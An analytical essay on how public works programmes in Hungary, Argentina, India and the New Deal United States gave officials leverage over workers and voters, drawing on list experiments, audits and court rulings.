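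The contracts lasted five and a half months on average in 2025, based on about 66,000 public workers at any one time and about 142,600 departures recorded in the bulletin. The March figures show 65,605 people leaving and 65,304 joining, so almost the whole workforce had its contracts renewed or replaced at once. Hungary holds parliamentary elections in April, so mayors decide who is on the new lists a few weeks before people vote.

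The scheme peaked at 223,000 participants in 2016 (Szombati, 2021, *The Consolidation of Authoritarian Rule in Rural Hungary*). It had 119,000 in January 2019 and 67,046 in December 2025. Nearly two thirds of those who remained had no more than eight years of elementary schooling, and 88 per cent lived in places that the government classes as disadvantaged. The bulletin lists 300 public workers in Aranyosapáti, a village of roughly 2,000 people.

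Few Hungarian public workers move on to ordinary jobs. *Lemerült az Orbán-kormány csodafegyvere*, Szalai's article in the left-leaning daily *Népszava*, reports the findings of the State Audit Office in August 2026. The share of public workers who returned to the ordinary labour market fell from 12.9 per cent in 2020 to 6.6 per cent in 2025. Of those who left the scheme, 58.8 per cent soon came back, typically within three months. The auditors blamed low schooling and personal circumstances, but also a lack of local jobs and buses.

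The mayors depend on the scheme too. In villages of fewer than 1,000 people, public workers make up 47.7 per cent of municipal staff, twice the national average, and they sweep the streets and help in social care. A mayor who needs this work done can't drive them all away. But nine in ten public workers hold unskilled jobs without supervisory duties, so the mayor can usually replace any one of them.

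### Asking villagers about threats

People may not admit to an interviewer that they were afraid to vote freely, so Mares and Young used a list experiment, which lets respondents report something sensitive without admitting to it individually. An interviewer reads out a list of statements and asks how many are true, but not which. A random half of respondents hear only harmless statements, and the other half hear the same list plus a sensitive one. If the first group averages 1.05 true statements and the second 1.11, about 6 per cent of people must have counted the sensitive one.

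The method can't hide the answer of anyone who counts every statement, so Mares and Young chose harmless statements that rarely all apply together. In the 2014 survey, these described two common events, such as people voting at different times of day, and one rare one. Nobody who heard only the harmless statements counted all three.

In May 2014, a month after Fidesz won a parliamentary election, interviewers spoke to 1,860 people in 93 communities in three poor counties, Baranya, Heves and Borsod-Abaúj-Zemplén. The interviewers used four lists of statements, each with one sensitive statement added. One was about worrying that a relative would lose a public works place if the respondent voted the wrong way. The others were about worry over debts to a moneylender, gifts in return for a vote, and hopes of a favour from the mayor's people. Between 5 and 7 per cent of respondents had experienced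 each of these.

About 900 people heard each version of a list, so the margin of error is around 4 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show that the worry about public works existed, but not whether it was more common than gifts. The counties were also chosen as likely places for such pressure, so the figures do not describe Hungary as a whole. The statement is about fear, which a villager can feel without hearing any threat.

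Villagers varied widely around this average. People who received public works, other welfare or informal credit were 12.9 percentage points more likely to report worrying about public works than people who received none. People who felt close to a party were more likely to have a public works place and more likely to fear losing it. Mares and Young call this the core voter's curse. Getting a job from a party might make people feel close to it, so as a check they predicted party loyalty from people's views on welfare and minorities. In this check, the pattern held for moneylenders but was weaker for public works.

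Stokes's model predicts pressure on mild opponents, but Hungarian brokers seem to have pressured their own supporters, probably because 96 per cent of those who had voted believed their ballot was secret. A mayor who can't see how people vote can still reward known supporters with work and then check that they turn up to vote. In one place in Heves county, brokers kept a list of Fidesz supporters for this purpose. Moneylenders also acted as brokers, and some residents said that their mayor protected a lender from the law in return for votes.

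Forcing supporters to vote means they can no longer stay at home in protest or show the mayor any doubt, though it may seem harmless compared with making opponents change sides. In ScienceBlog's *Study documents electoral corruption in Hungary*, Mares considers coercion worse than the other kinds of clientelism because threatened voters can hardly refuse.

### Gratitude or fear

The Orbán government defended the scheme with the slogan "work instead of benefits". It argued that idle people had lost the habit of working, that villages needed the work done, and that unemployment had fallen sharply from about 11 per cent in 2010. The State Audit Office accepts that the programme met its aims at first. *Workfare Schemes as a Tool For Preventing the Further Impoverishment*, by Keller, Kovács and colleagues, draws on interviews conducted in rural Hungary between 2013 and 2015 and also treats the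 scheme as having kept the rural poor from becoming poorer.

The unemployment argument was weak at first but became stronger. Official statistics count public workers as employed. In 2016 the unemployment rate was about 5 per cent, and counting the 223,000 public workers as unemployed would have roughly doubled it. KSH's *4 million 619 thousand people in employment, unemployment rate at 4.5%* (2026), from the national statistical office, gives a rate of 4.5 per cent for April 2026. Counting the remaining 67,000 public workers as unemployed would raise it only to just under 6 per cent, so most of the fall in unemployment was real by then. But the fall continued while the scheme shrank by 70 per cent and hardly anyone moved from it into ordinary work, so economic growth and emigration explain it better than public works do.

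A defender can also say that participants voted for Fidesz because they were glad to have the job, and Szombati's fieldwork gives this some support. Szombati argues that mayors at first used the scheme to punish the poor, then found this less rewarding and began to look after those they considered deserving. This "illiberal paternalism", as Szombati calls it, gave people some security as well as subjection.

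Corvinus University's *Patronized agents* summarises a working paper by the economist Balázs Reizer and co-authors that tries to establish whether the scheme won votes through gratitude or fear. They found that places went to settlements in a pattern that suited Fidesz, and that the scheme won votes for Fidesz nationally and for mayors locally. They then compared settlements on either side of a boundary, a method that depends on neighbouring villages being alike in most other ways. They concluded that the extra votes came from the threat of losing the work, not from the scheme's popularity. This fits the list experiment, in which people reported the fear themselves.

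### After the election of April 2026

On 12 April 2026 Fidesz lost to Péter Magyar's Tisza party after 16 years in power. In *The Dependence Paradox*, Messing and Durst (2026) describe the election day they spent in a village in northern Hungary. They saw a local contractor checking a list in a car outside the polling station, and villagers going on to the sports field, where money changed hands. Across Hungary's 3,155 settlements, Fidesz did better where a larger share of people had little schooling.

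Messing and Durst attribute this to state television and to dependence on mayors and church charities that control work, medicine, food and credit. Their figures are for whole settlements, so they can't show how public workers voted. The mayor mattered less where villagers had another source of news or help. From occasional fieldwork in Borsod county, Messing and Durst report that Tisza won in some poor places where independent activists had kept going or where local business owners had influence of their own.

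Fidesz lost even though the mayors' networks still worked, partly because those networks were small. The roughly 67,000 public workers were equal to about 1 per cent of the number of people who voted. A party that loses votes in the cities cannot make up for them in a few hundred villages, though the villagers have still had to live under their mayor's control.

The change of government did not remove the mayors, who won five-year terms in 2024. Messing and Durst expect the end of clientelism to depend on whether Tisza can dismantle local power structures, and warn that poor families have long relied on patrons to get by. Some voted for Fidesz partly because they feared losing their patrons. Tisza can change the law because it won a constitutional majority, as Gizińska notes in *Technocratic renewal*.

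The government's published plans for public works so far deal more with how money is spent than with how workers are chosen. Portfolio's *Bekeményít a kormány a közmunkásoknál* (2026) describes the 2027 inspection plan from the Social and Family Affairs Ministry. Under Orbán, the Interior Ministry, which also ran the police, was responsible for the scheme. Inspectors may now count each worker only once towards the annual quota. In 2025 they made 3,569 inspections and counted 33,088 workers, but nobody could tell how many different people that was. They will also check who uses machinery bought with grants, whether goods are really in the warehouse, and whether income from sales goes back into the programme. These are sensible checks on fraud, but a mayor could pass all of them and still give work only to supporters.

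### From Plan Trabajar to the heads-of-household programme

Argentina's Plan Trabajar, a temporary work programme that began in 1996, was small and selective. The later heads-of-household programme, Jefes y Jefas de Hogar Desocupados, also provided temporary work but took in almost everyone who applied during a few months of 2002, when the economy had collapsed and more than a fifth of the workforce was unemployed.

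| | Plan Trabajar | Heads-of-household programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualified | Unemployed people without unemployment insurance, up to the number of places | Unemployed household heads with children under 18 or disabled dependants |
| Who decided | Labour Ministry shared money among provinces; local bodies proposed projects and found workers | Municipalities registered applicants; the social security agency checked them |
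| Monthly pay | Up to 200 pesos, then equal to $200 | 150 pesos, worth about $40 by mid-2002 |
| Work | Projects of up to six months | About 20 hours a week of community work, training or study |
| Size | Around 100,000 at a time | About 2 million at its peak in 2003 |

The economists Jyotsna Jalan and Martin Ravallion estimated that 80 per cent of participants in Plan Trabajar came from the poorest fifth of the population, largely because the pay was too low to attract many others. But around two million people were unemployed, about twenty for every place, so somebody had to choose who got one.

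In Argentina, mayors and the Peronists' neighbourhood brokers chose many of the participants. Groups of unemployed people known as *piqueteros* also blocked main roads until officials gave them a share of places, which their leaders then distributed. The political scientist Germán Lodola found that protest helped to determine which provinces received money. The effect of party favouritism is harder to isolate because Peronists governed many of the poorer provinces, where need was greatest.

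The 2002 programme presented its payment as a family's right to social inclusion. Anyone who met the conditions could apply at the town hall, and councils that included unions, churches and charities were supposed to oversee this. Brokers have little to offer when nearly everyone can get the same payment by filling in a form. The social security agency also checked applications against payroll and pension records, and later paid many participants by bank card, so their money no longer passed through local intermediaries.

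Emanuela Galasso and Ravallion studied the programme by comparing participants with similar applicants who had not yet received payments. They found that it reduced extreme poverty and unemployment, although about half of participants would otherwise not have been looking for work. Many families received the money without qualifying, and some that qualified received nothing. Favouritism may explain some of these errors, but officials also had no way of checking work that employers never declared, so the errors alone aren't evidence that brokers ran the scheme.

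Enrolling nearly everyone had removed most local control over admission, but local officials regained some power when the government closed enrolment in May 2002. A family that lost its income in June could not join by right and had to ask someone for help. Those already enrolled could not easily replace the payment, which made them vulnerable to threats of removal. Municipalities and *piquetero* organisations assigned the work and reported who had done it, so they could overlook the absences of a loyal participant and report those of a troublesome one.

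Local politicians varied in how much they used this power. Szwarcberg, a political scientist who studied Argentine municipalities, found that among candidates with the activists and goods to practise clientelism, about as many rejected it as preferred it. For *Curbing Clientelism in Argentina*, Weitz-Shapiro interviewed a local official who described her office as "very independent" in running social programmes. Weitz-Shapiro argues that mayors give up clientelism where elections are competitive and many voters are middle-class, because those voters punish it. Elections are therefore least likely to protect residents from the mayor in poor towns with one dominant party, where residents most need that protection.

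Later governments ran both kinds of programme at the same time. From 2009 the social security agency paid a child allowance directly to parents without formal jobs. Parents had to show school and health records to receive part of it, but no broker decided who got it. In the same year the government created a scheme of work cooperatives and gave mayors around Buenos Aires a large role in choosing their members, and organisations that were left out protested. The scheme's successor, Potenciar Trabajo, had more than a million participants by 2022, and municipalities and social movements again certified their hours. In 2024 prosecutors accused leaders of one movement, Polo Obrero, of making participants attend marches to keep their places, which the leaders denied.

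## India's legal right to work and its replacement

Jobless villagers in Hungary or Argentina usually needed someone in office to pick them for a place on a work scheme. India's Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Act of 2005 instead gave every rural household a legal right to paid work on request. It was the largest attempt anywhere to replace officials' discretion with an entitlement. Parliament passed a new act in December 2025, which replaced the 2005 act on 1 July 2026.

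### How to claim a job

Under *The Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Act, 2005* (India Code, 2005), a household first registered with its elected village council. The council issued a job card listing the adults willing to do unskilled manual work, and any of them could apply for work, orally or in writing, and get a dated receipt. Officials had 15 days to offer a job, typically digging ponds or building roads near the village. If they missed the deadline, the applicant could claim an unemployment allowance of at least a quarter of the wage for the first 30 days in a year and half the wage after that. Each household could claim 100 days of work a year.

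The law also required payment within a fortnight. The council had to give its attendance registers (muster rolls), bills and vouchers to the village assembly, a meeting open to every local voter. The assembly checked them in a "social audit".

The scheme had no means test, because hard work at low pay put off most people who did not need it. The penalty for refusing work was light, and close to zero in the leverage model. Someone who turned down a job lost the right to the allowance for three months but could apply for work again at once.

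The central government paid all unskilled wages and up to three quarters of the cost of materials, while the state government paid the rest of the materials cost and the whole unemployment allowance. This gave states a reason to provide work. If the wage was 300 rupees a day and materials made up 40 per cent of a project's cost, the legal maximum, a day's work would have cost the state about 50 rupees, while turning the applicant away would have cost it at least 75.

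### Why asking was often not enough

The incentive worked only if staff recorded the request, because the 15 days did not begin without a dated receipt. The staff who had to issue the receipt answered to the government that would owe the allowance. Many took applications only when they had a project that needed workers, so official records showed that nearly everyone who asked got work. States seldom paid the allowance.

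Puja Dutta, Rinku Murgai, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle used a national household survey from 2009–10 instead of these records. About 45 per cent of rural households had wanted work under the scheme, and 44 per cent of those had received none. Shortages of work were worst in poor states such as Bihar, where need was greatest but the administration was weakest.

The same four researchers then tested whether villagers in Bihar were missing out on work because they did not know their rights. They showed a film about the guarantee in 40 randomly chosen villages out of 150. Residents learned more about their rights, but they still had to persuade a clerk to record the date of their request for work, and they did not get more work.

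Spending was supposed to follow demand, but the finance ministry fixed a budget each year, and payments slowed as it ran out. Rajendran Narayanan, Sakina Dhorajiwala and Rajesh Golani examined about nine million wage payments made in ten states in 2016–17 and found that only 21 per cent arrived on time. The central government took more than 50 days on average to transfer the money after local officials had done their part. Compensation for late pay was 0.05 per cent a day, which is less than one rupee a day on a week's wages of 1,800 rupees. People who could not wait that long for their wages stopped applying, which officials could read as a fall in demand.

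According to The Pioneer's *Average MGNREGS workdays fell to 43 in FY26, lowest in decade* (2026), participating households worked an average of 43 days in 2025–26, and the yearly average had stayed between 38 and 52 days since 2008–09. Some families wanted fewer than the promised 100 days, so the gap between the average and 100 does not measure broken promises exactly, but the survey suggests that many wanted more work than they got.

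### The stop of funds to West Bengal

The act allowed the central government, on receiving a complaint of misuse, to order an investigation and "if necessary" stop releasing funds, provided that it put things right within a reasonable time. In March 2022 the central government stopped paying West Bengal, where the governing party, the Trinamool Congress, fiercely opposed the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs nationally. More than seven million households there had worked under the scheme in the previous year.

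Central inspectors had found real irregularities in several districts. But the funding stop affected the whole state, including people who had already done the work but had not been paid. The state government began paying these arrears itself in early 2024, shortly before a national election, and so took credit for money the workers were already owed. In the 1930s, Harry Hopkins had also found that refusing a grant hurt the unemployed more than the governor.

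In June 2025 the Calcutta High Court ordered the central government to restart the scheme from 1 August. The judges held that the law did not allow the government to suspend the guarantee indefinitely, although it could impose extra conditions to prevent fraud. The Supreme Court dismissed the central government's appeal in October. By then workers had gone more than three years without the guarantee, and no court could restore the days of work they had lost. Their legal claim was against the state government, which no longer had the money to honour it.

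### Did parties favour their own voters?

Whether politics influenced spending under the scheme seems to depend on the place and on who was making the decision. Megan Sheahan, Yanyan Liu, Christopher Barrett and Sudha Narayanan studied spending in the subdistricts of Andhra Pradesh, a southern state known for running the scheme well. They found that need explained most of the variation in spending, with no sign of partisan spending before the 2009 elections and a small advantage for politically favoured areas afterwards.

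In Rajasthan, Bhanu Gupta and Abhiroop Mukhopadhyay found that more of the scheme's money went to subdistricts where the Congress party, then in power, had won less than 39 per cent of local council seats. This happened mainly in places with a Congress member of parliament. It looks like an attempt to win over areas where the party was weak, as Stokes's model of political machines predicts.

West Bengal has the clearest evidence of favouritism inside villages. Subhasish Dey and Kunal Sen compared wards that a council's ruling party had narrowly won with wards it had narrowly lost, which should otherwise have been similar. The party spent significantly more under the scheme in its own wards and gained votes there at the next council election, though the pattern differed between the state's two main parties. In a household survey in one West Bengal district, Upasak Das found that active supporters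 of the local ruling party were more likely to get work.

The village council could still favour loyal wards under the legal right to work. It shared out jobs among applicants and ran at least half of all projects, measured by cost, so its leaders could start a project in a loyal ward and tell people elsewhere that no work was available yet. Applicants from a neglected ward were entitled to the unemployment allowance only if someone had recorded their applications.

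### Village audits in Andhra Pradesh

Most states left the social audit to the village assembly, which the council leader could often dominate. Andhra Pradesh set up a separate body to organise it. Its staff trained young people from workers' families, who went door to door checking the muster rolls and payment records against what each worker remembered. They read out their findings at a public hearing, with the accused officials present.

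Farzana Afridi and Vegard Iversen used official audit reports to track 300 village councils in eight districts over three rounds of audits between 2006 and 2010. Audits did not significantly increase the amount of work people got. The sum missing in each case of wage fraud fell modestly, but the number of cases involving materials, such as inflated bills for stone or cement, rose. Materials fraud is harder for labourers to spot, because they know how many days they worked but cannot easily tell how much cement went into a culvert. Part of the rise could also be due to auditors getting better at finding fraud.

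Officials recovered little of the missing money and rarely dismissed or prosecuted anyone. Because theft was exposed but rarely punished, some officials probably learned to steal in ways that villagers could not see. The audits still gave workers a regular chance to contradict an official in public with the records available, which workers in Hungary lacked.

### Digital attendance and identity checks

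The central government introduced a mobile app to stop councils from falsifying muster rolls to claim wages for people who had never turned up. From January 2023, supervisors on most worksites had to upload photographs of the workers twice a day, stamped with the time and location. In July 2025 the rural development ministry told states that local staff were uploading irrelevant pictures and photographs of other photographs, and ordered officials to check the images by hand. Workers who had turned up could lose a day's pay if a phone died or the signal was weak.

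From January 2024 the government required wages to go through a second system, based on Aadhaar, the national identity number linked to a person's fingerprints and iris scans. The number had to match on the job card, at the bank and in the payments network. The government meant this to remove duplicate and invented workers and to stop middlemen diverting wages, but a misspelt name could block a real worker's pay.

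Identity checks can help workers if officials do not make them a condition of being paid. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied an earlier biometric card that Andhra Pradesh introduced in random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. Village agents checked workers' fingerprints and paid them in cash. Payments arrived sooner, and theft between the treasury and the worker fell by about 40 per cent. Access to work did not decline, and people without a card could still collect their pay the old way.

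The national system made far fewer allowances for people whose records did not match. The government told Parliament that officials had deleted about 52 million workers' names in 2022–23, compared with about 15 million the year before. It attributed the deletions to duplicates, deaths, migration and people who no longer wanted work. LibTech India, a group of researchers and activists that tracks the scheme's data, argued that local staff under pressure to meet linking targets had also removed genuine workers whose papers were hard to match. During a new round of identity checks in October and November 2025, the group counted about 2.7 million deletions in five weeks, including some 600,000 people recorded as having worked recently. Some of those may have been the invented workers the checks were meant to catch, but real workers would have learned they had been deleted only when they asked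 for a job.

Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a reform in Bihar that checked officials instead. Village councils could draw money only after entering the names of the workers they owed, so funds no longer sat in their accounts. Spending fell by about a quarter, but an independent survey found no drop in the number of people getting work. The number of fake households in the records also fell.

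Much of this data is public. The scheme's website lists workers by village, with the days they worked and the wages they earned. Auditors and groups such as LibTech depend on it, but a moneylender or a party organiser can look up the same names. Biometric records are not public, and the government that holds them also decides which workers have passed the check.

### The act of December 2025

Parliament replaced the guarantee with an act known as VB-G RAM G. Its full name combines the government's slogan of a "developed India" with a promise of rural employment and livelihoods. The act, published in India Code as *The Viksit Bharat—Guarantee for Rozgar And Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* (2025), keeps the job card, the 15-day deadline, the allowance and the social audit, but changes who pays.

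| | 2005 act | 2025 act |
|---|---|---|
| Days of work per household | 100 | 125 |
| Unskilled wages | Central government pays all | States pay 40 per cent, or 10 per cent in the north-east and the Himalayas |
| Budget | Based on states' estimates of demand, within the yearly central budget | Central government sets each state's allocation; the state pays for anything above it |
| Unemployment allowance | State pays | State pays |
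| Farming seasons | No pause | No work for 60 days a year around sowing and harvest |
| Attendance | Muster rolls, with the app added later | Daily biometric record, open to the public |
| Stopping a state's funds | Allowed after a complaint | Allowed, in almost identical words |
| Maximum fine for breaking the act | 1,000 rupees | 10,000 rupees |

The new cost-sharing reverses the old incentive. With a wage of 300 rupees and the maximum share spent on materials, a day's work costs most states 200 rupees while their allocation lasts and 500 once it has run out. Refusing that work costs at least 75 rupees, or 150 after the first 30 days. So a state usually saves money by turning people away, even if it pays every allowance it owes. The exception is when a household already qualifies for the higher allowance and the work needs hardly any materials, so that a day's work costs the state about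 120 rupees.

Households still have a legal claim to 125 days of work, but the claim is against a state government that may not be able to afford it. *Centre releases VB G RAM G framework* (Nair, 2026) describes the change as a decisive shift away from the demand-driven approach.

The act requires states to announce the 60-day pause in advance and lets them choose different dates for different districts or villages. The government says the pause is meant to keep enough farm labour available. It also removes labourers' alternative to private farm work when farmers need them most, which weakens labourers' position in bargaining over wages. It is unclear whether someone turned away during the pause can claim the allowance.

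Some new clauses protect workers. Officials must resolve a complaint within 15 days or the system passes it up to the next level, and every district must have an ombudsperson. The council may cancel a household's card only if it is a duplicate, the family has moved away for good or all the adults have died. But that clause doesn't cover the removal of individual names from a card, which accounted for many deletions. Cards also expire after three years, and to renew one a household must satisfy an official again through "due verification".

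Complaints may become more public. The council must hold weekly meetings to present payments and complaints to the village, and the act has no rule for withholding complainants' names. Someone who reports the council's leader for demanding a bribe could hear the complaint read out at a meeting the leader called. The act also provides for the use of AI in planning, audits and fraud checks, but leaves the details to later rules.

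### The government's case and the critics' case

*Reforming MGNREGA for Viksit Bharat* (2025), published by the government's Press Information Bureau, argues that rising incomes, better roads and digital access have changed what villages need. In the act's official statement of reasons, the rural development minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, also promised to divide money between states more fairly, using objective measures.

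The argument about fairness has some merit. Under the old system, money followed recorded demand, which favoured states with competent offices over poorer ones that failed to register requests. A formula also makes it harder for the central government to reward friendly states. According to The News Minute's *What changes as VB-G RAM G replaces MGNREGA*, the government will use the formula by which India already shares tax revenue among the states. But that formula was not designed to respond to a drought or a wave of layoffs, and the central government can still stop a state's funds after a complaint, so another dispute like West Bengal's is possible.

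Opposition parties and civil society groups say the act weakens a right. The News Minute reports that at least three states, Bihar, Madhya Pradesh and Jharkhand, formally objected to paying 40 per cent of the cost. Two of them are BJP-ruled, so the objections were not purely partisan. Sangeetha G (2026) reports in *VB G RAM G* that states' costs will rise about fourfold to 353 billion rupees, and by between five and 24 times in a few states. Chouhan's totals imply that states will pay even more, over 550 billion rupees between July 2026 and March 2027.

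### The first months

The act took effect in all rural areas, including West Bengal, on 1 July 2026, according to webindia123's *West Bengal rolls out VB-G RAM G Scheme* (2026). Pay was supposed to rise. IANS's *VB-G RAM G Act* (2026), a news agency report from that day, gives a floor of 300 rupees a day and a new national average of 327. But the average wage paid was 283 rupees, according to a September government factsheet summarised in Prokerala's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026). The act links pay to measured output, so someone who digs less than the set amount earns less than the daily rate, and the floor does not guarantee 300 rupees for a day's work.

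Work fell sharply at first. Pudhari News' *VB-G RAM G Scheme* (2026) reports that employment in July was 50 per cent lower than a year earlier, a five-year low. Madhyamam (2026), a Malayalam-language newspaper, reports a drop from 153 million workdays to 77 million. Moneycontrol Hindi (2026), a business news site, cites central government sources who attribute the drop to the sowing pause, delays in the changeover and lower migration from states such as Bihar and West Bengal. The delays should be temporary, but the sowing pause will recur every year.

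By 24 September the new scheme had generated 317 million workdays. If the 77 million workdays were July's total, the daily pace had risen by about three quarters since then, but it was still slow compared with the budget. Chouhan expects central and state governments to spend more than 1.51 trillion rupees in the nine months to March 2027, which would fund about 3.2 billion workdays at the current wage and with materials at their maximum share. The scheme had delivered a tenth of those workdays with almost a third of the period gone. A lack of allocated money therefore does not explain the slow start, although some states may be holding back because each workday now costs them more.

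At a press conference in June, before the new act took effect, participants in the old scheme said work was already harder to get (*Activists demand repeal of VB-G RAM G*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The new rules cannot have caused this directly, but officials may have approved fewer projects as the old law came to an end.

States have until 1 January 2027 to adopt their own schemes under the act. These schemes will set the rate of the unemployment allowance and the conditions for claiming it. The act itself fixes only the minimum rate and makes the allowance subject to each state's "economic capacity".

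## Pay, private employers and the right to organise

India's new rural employment act stops public works for 60 days a year around sowing and harvest so that farmers can find labourers. American farmers wanted New Deal relief work to stop at those times too, and they often got their way. A scheme that pays less than farm work and releases people when farmers ask for them supports farmers' workers between harvests at public expense. If the scheme pays more than farm work and has places for those who want them, farmers have to match its pay, which sets a floor under private wages without inspectors.

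### The security wage

The Civil Works Administration of 1933–34 paid the going local wage for a full working week. Macdonald (1939), a radical critic of the New Deal, thought it by far the most generous of the relief programmes. The WPA instead paid a fixed monthly "security wage", which depended on the worker's skill, the region and the size of the largest town in the county. According to the agency's *Final Report on the WPA Program* (1946), Roosevelt wanted this wage to be more than the dole but not "so large as to encourage the rejection of opportunities for private employment".

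| Region, July 1935 | Unskilled, big city | Unskilled, rural county | Skilled, big city | Skilled, rural county |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-east, most of the Midwest, West | $55 | $40 | $85 | $55 |
| Border states such as Maryland and West Virginia | $45 | $32 | $72 | $44 |
| Upper and western South, such as Virginia and Louisiana | $35 | $21 | $68 | $38 |
| Deep South, with Florida, the Carolinas and Tennessee | $30 | $19 | $68 | $35 |

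The WPA pay schedule did not mention race, but in the cities of the Deep South it paid skilled workers 80 per cent of the northern rate and unskilled workers only 55 per cent. Most Black southerners on the WPA were unskilled or were classed as unskilled by local officials. The lowest southern rate rose in steps from $19 a month in 1935 to $31.20 in 1939, when Congress ruled that regional pay gaps could not exceed differences in the cost of living.

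Skilled workers in the North objected that the WPA's monthly wage came to too little per hour. It at first required 120 to 140 hours a month, so a carpenter on $85 a month earned 61 to 71 cents an hour, well below union scale in many cities. Unions feared that private builders would cut their rates to match. In February 1935 the Senate had voted by 44 to 43 to make the new programme pay prevailing wages, but it backed down when Roosevelt threatened a veto. That September the WPA agreed to shorten hours instead. State offices divided the monthly wage by the local hourly rate to set each worker's hours, so at $1.25 an hour the carpenter worked 68 hours a month. In 1936 Congress required the WPA by law to pay prevailing hourly rates.

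In *Wage wars* (2000), the sociologists Amenta and Halfmann studied who supported generous relief by examining Senate roll calls on WPA pay and differences in pay between states. They returned to the votes in *Who Voted with Hopkins?* (2001). They argue that support was weakest where state laws kept many poor people from voting and where parties relied on patronage. The southern labourers who stood to gain most from higher WPA pay often could not vote for the senators who set it.

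### The strike of July 1939

Short hours caused trouble on the projects, since the bricklayers might finish their month while the labourers still had two weeks to go. Some skilled workers also took private jobs in their free time, which annoyed tradesmen outside the WPA. In the summer of 1938 about a fifth of all WPA workers had outside earnings, typically around $10 a month. The relief act of 1939 ended the arrangement by requiring 130 hours a month from everyone for the same monthly wage. Most labourers already worked that long and lost nothing, but the carpenter's hourly pay fell from $1.25 to 65 cents.

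Building workers walked out within days, and at the peak more than 100,000 people were on strike. Roosevelt told reporters that nobody could strike against the government. The WPA's head, Colonel Francis Harrington, ordered the dismissal of anyone who stayed away for five days in a row, and most strikers went back. In Minneapolis an unemployed man died after police fired on a crowd outside a sewing project. Federal prosecutors later charged more than 100 people there, and juries convicted about 30 of them. The prosecutors used a clause that Congress had meant to protect relief workers, which made it a crime to deprive them of their benefits by force or threats.

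The Work Projects Administration mentions only sporadic sit-down strikes, which it calls "fairly large" in Minneapolis, and says that unions soon accepted the change and private wage rates did not fall. The agency had a strong motive to play down the dispute, but Congress did leave the 130-hour month in place.

The strikers had little to bargain with. A strike stops a private firm's income, but a relief agency saves money when its workers stay at home. They did have a right to organise, which was unusual for the time. WPA rules forbade officials to favour or punish anyone over union membership, and a worker could take a grievance from the project to the district, the state and finally Washington. The Workers' Alliance, a union of WPA workers and unemployed people, told Congress in 1939 that it had more than 260,000 members, although only about a quarter could pay their dues regularly. It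 could lobby and bring complaints, but the WPA recognised no union as the sole representative of its workers.

### Dismissal after 18 months

The same act ordered the WPA to dismiss everyone who had worked for it continuously for more than 18 months, except veterans. Those dismissed could return only after at least 30 days off the rolls, and only if a welfare agency found them needy again. The WPA never had enough jobs for everyone it had certified, and people on the waiting list had a fair claim to a turn.

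The WPA dropped more than three quarters of a million workers under the rule in July and August 1939. A WPA survey in 23 cities found that only about one in eight of those dismissed had a private job by November. The rule did little to move people into ordinary work because the jobs did not exist. Congress softened it for 1941–42, so that the WPA dismissed long-serving workers only if someone with similar skills had been waiting for three months.

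A fixed time limit gives workers some protection, because a foreman cannot use it to single anyone out. But the 18-month rule sent people back to the local relief office, where someone had to reassess their case. In the summer of the strike, it also removed the workers who had been there long enough to know one another and the grievance procedure.

### Workers for the harvest

From 1937 the law required the WPA to dismiss anyone who refused a private job at prevailing wages and under reasonable conditions. Officials could bar them for as long as the job would have lasted, up to 90 days. Those who took such a job could return to the WPA at once if they lost it through no fault of their own and were still in need. The terms were reasonable on paper, and Hopkins promised not to push people off the rolls to supply cheap labour, but the prevailing wage in a cotton county was whatever the planters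 paid.

The pattern began before the WPA. *Harvest and Relief* (Kidney, 1935) reports that strawberry growers at Wallace, North Carolina, complained that pickers preferred to stay on relief. Investigators found as many as 20 men, women and children sleeping in one small room, and net earnings of perhaps 35 cents a day. That came to $2.10 for six days' picking, while relief paid a family $2 to $3 a week. Relief officials cut off those who refused to pick, and the growers got their berries picked. When the federal relief agency checked 195 alleged refusals of work in Baltimore, it found that four were plainly unjustified. The agency had an interest in the result because it was checking its own clients, but newspapers had based their stories on much less evidence.

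In Bibb County, Georgia, the WPA moved 116 labourers from a road project to the cotton fields, according to TIME's *FARMERS*. Pickers there got 50 cents for a hundred pounds, so someone who picked 200 pounds earned a dollar, while the WPA paid an unskilled man about $2 for eight hours. Sixty-eight labourers refused to go, and the WPA promptly struck 20 of them off its payroll. In November 1937, after an early frost, more than 1,700 WPA workers cut sugar cane in Louisiana, with 1,000 more on call, according to the Works Progress Administration's *1,700 WPA Workers Meet Emergency in Louisiana Cane Fields* (1937). The frozen cane crop was a real emergency, unlike the low pay for picking cotton in Bibb County.

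Federal officials knew that too many pickers would push wages down. In September 1936 the Works Progress Administration told its state administrators to avoid an oversupply of labour in the cotton fields. By February 1942 farmers were losing workers to the army and the war factories, and the agency was ordering what the title of its press release called a "vigorous" programme to place its workers on farms.

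*Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture* (Alston and Ferrie, 1985) argues that southern landlords won workers' loyalty by giving them credit, housing and protection, and so spent less on supervising them. A federal benefit could have replaced those favours, so southern legislators resisted it. *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South* (Alston and Ferrie, 1993) finds that large landowners kept such programmes out until machines took over the cotton harvest in the 1950s. Work relief suited planters better because they could get workers back when they needed them. The historical survey *South, Great Depression in the* describes relief supporting surplus workers through winter and early summer, after which planters hired them for the harvest with the help of sympathetic officials.

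### What a better-run guarantee did to private wages

The best evidence on the opposite case comes from the biometric payment cards that Andhra Pradesh introduced subdistrict by subdistrict, in random order. In *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023) studied the reform's effects on the whole local economy, not only on the payments. Each subdistrict had roughly 60,000 people, so most of the effects on neighbours and private employers fell within the area that had the cards.

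Participating households earned 14 per cent more, and poverty fell by 26 per cent. Only 14 per cent of the extra income came from the public scheme. The rest came from elsewhere, as private wages and private employment both rose. Muralidharan and colleagues report that the reform did not increase government spending on the programme. The lowest wage that workers would accept rose, as one would expect if the guarantee had become a more credible alternative to farm work.

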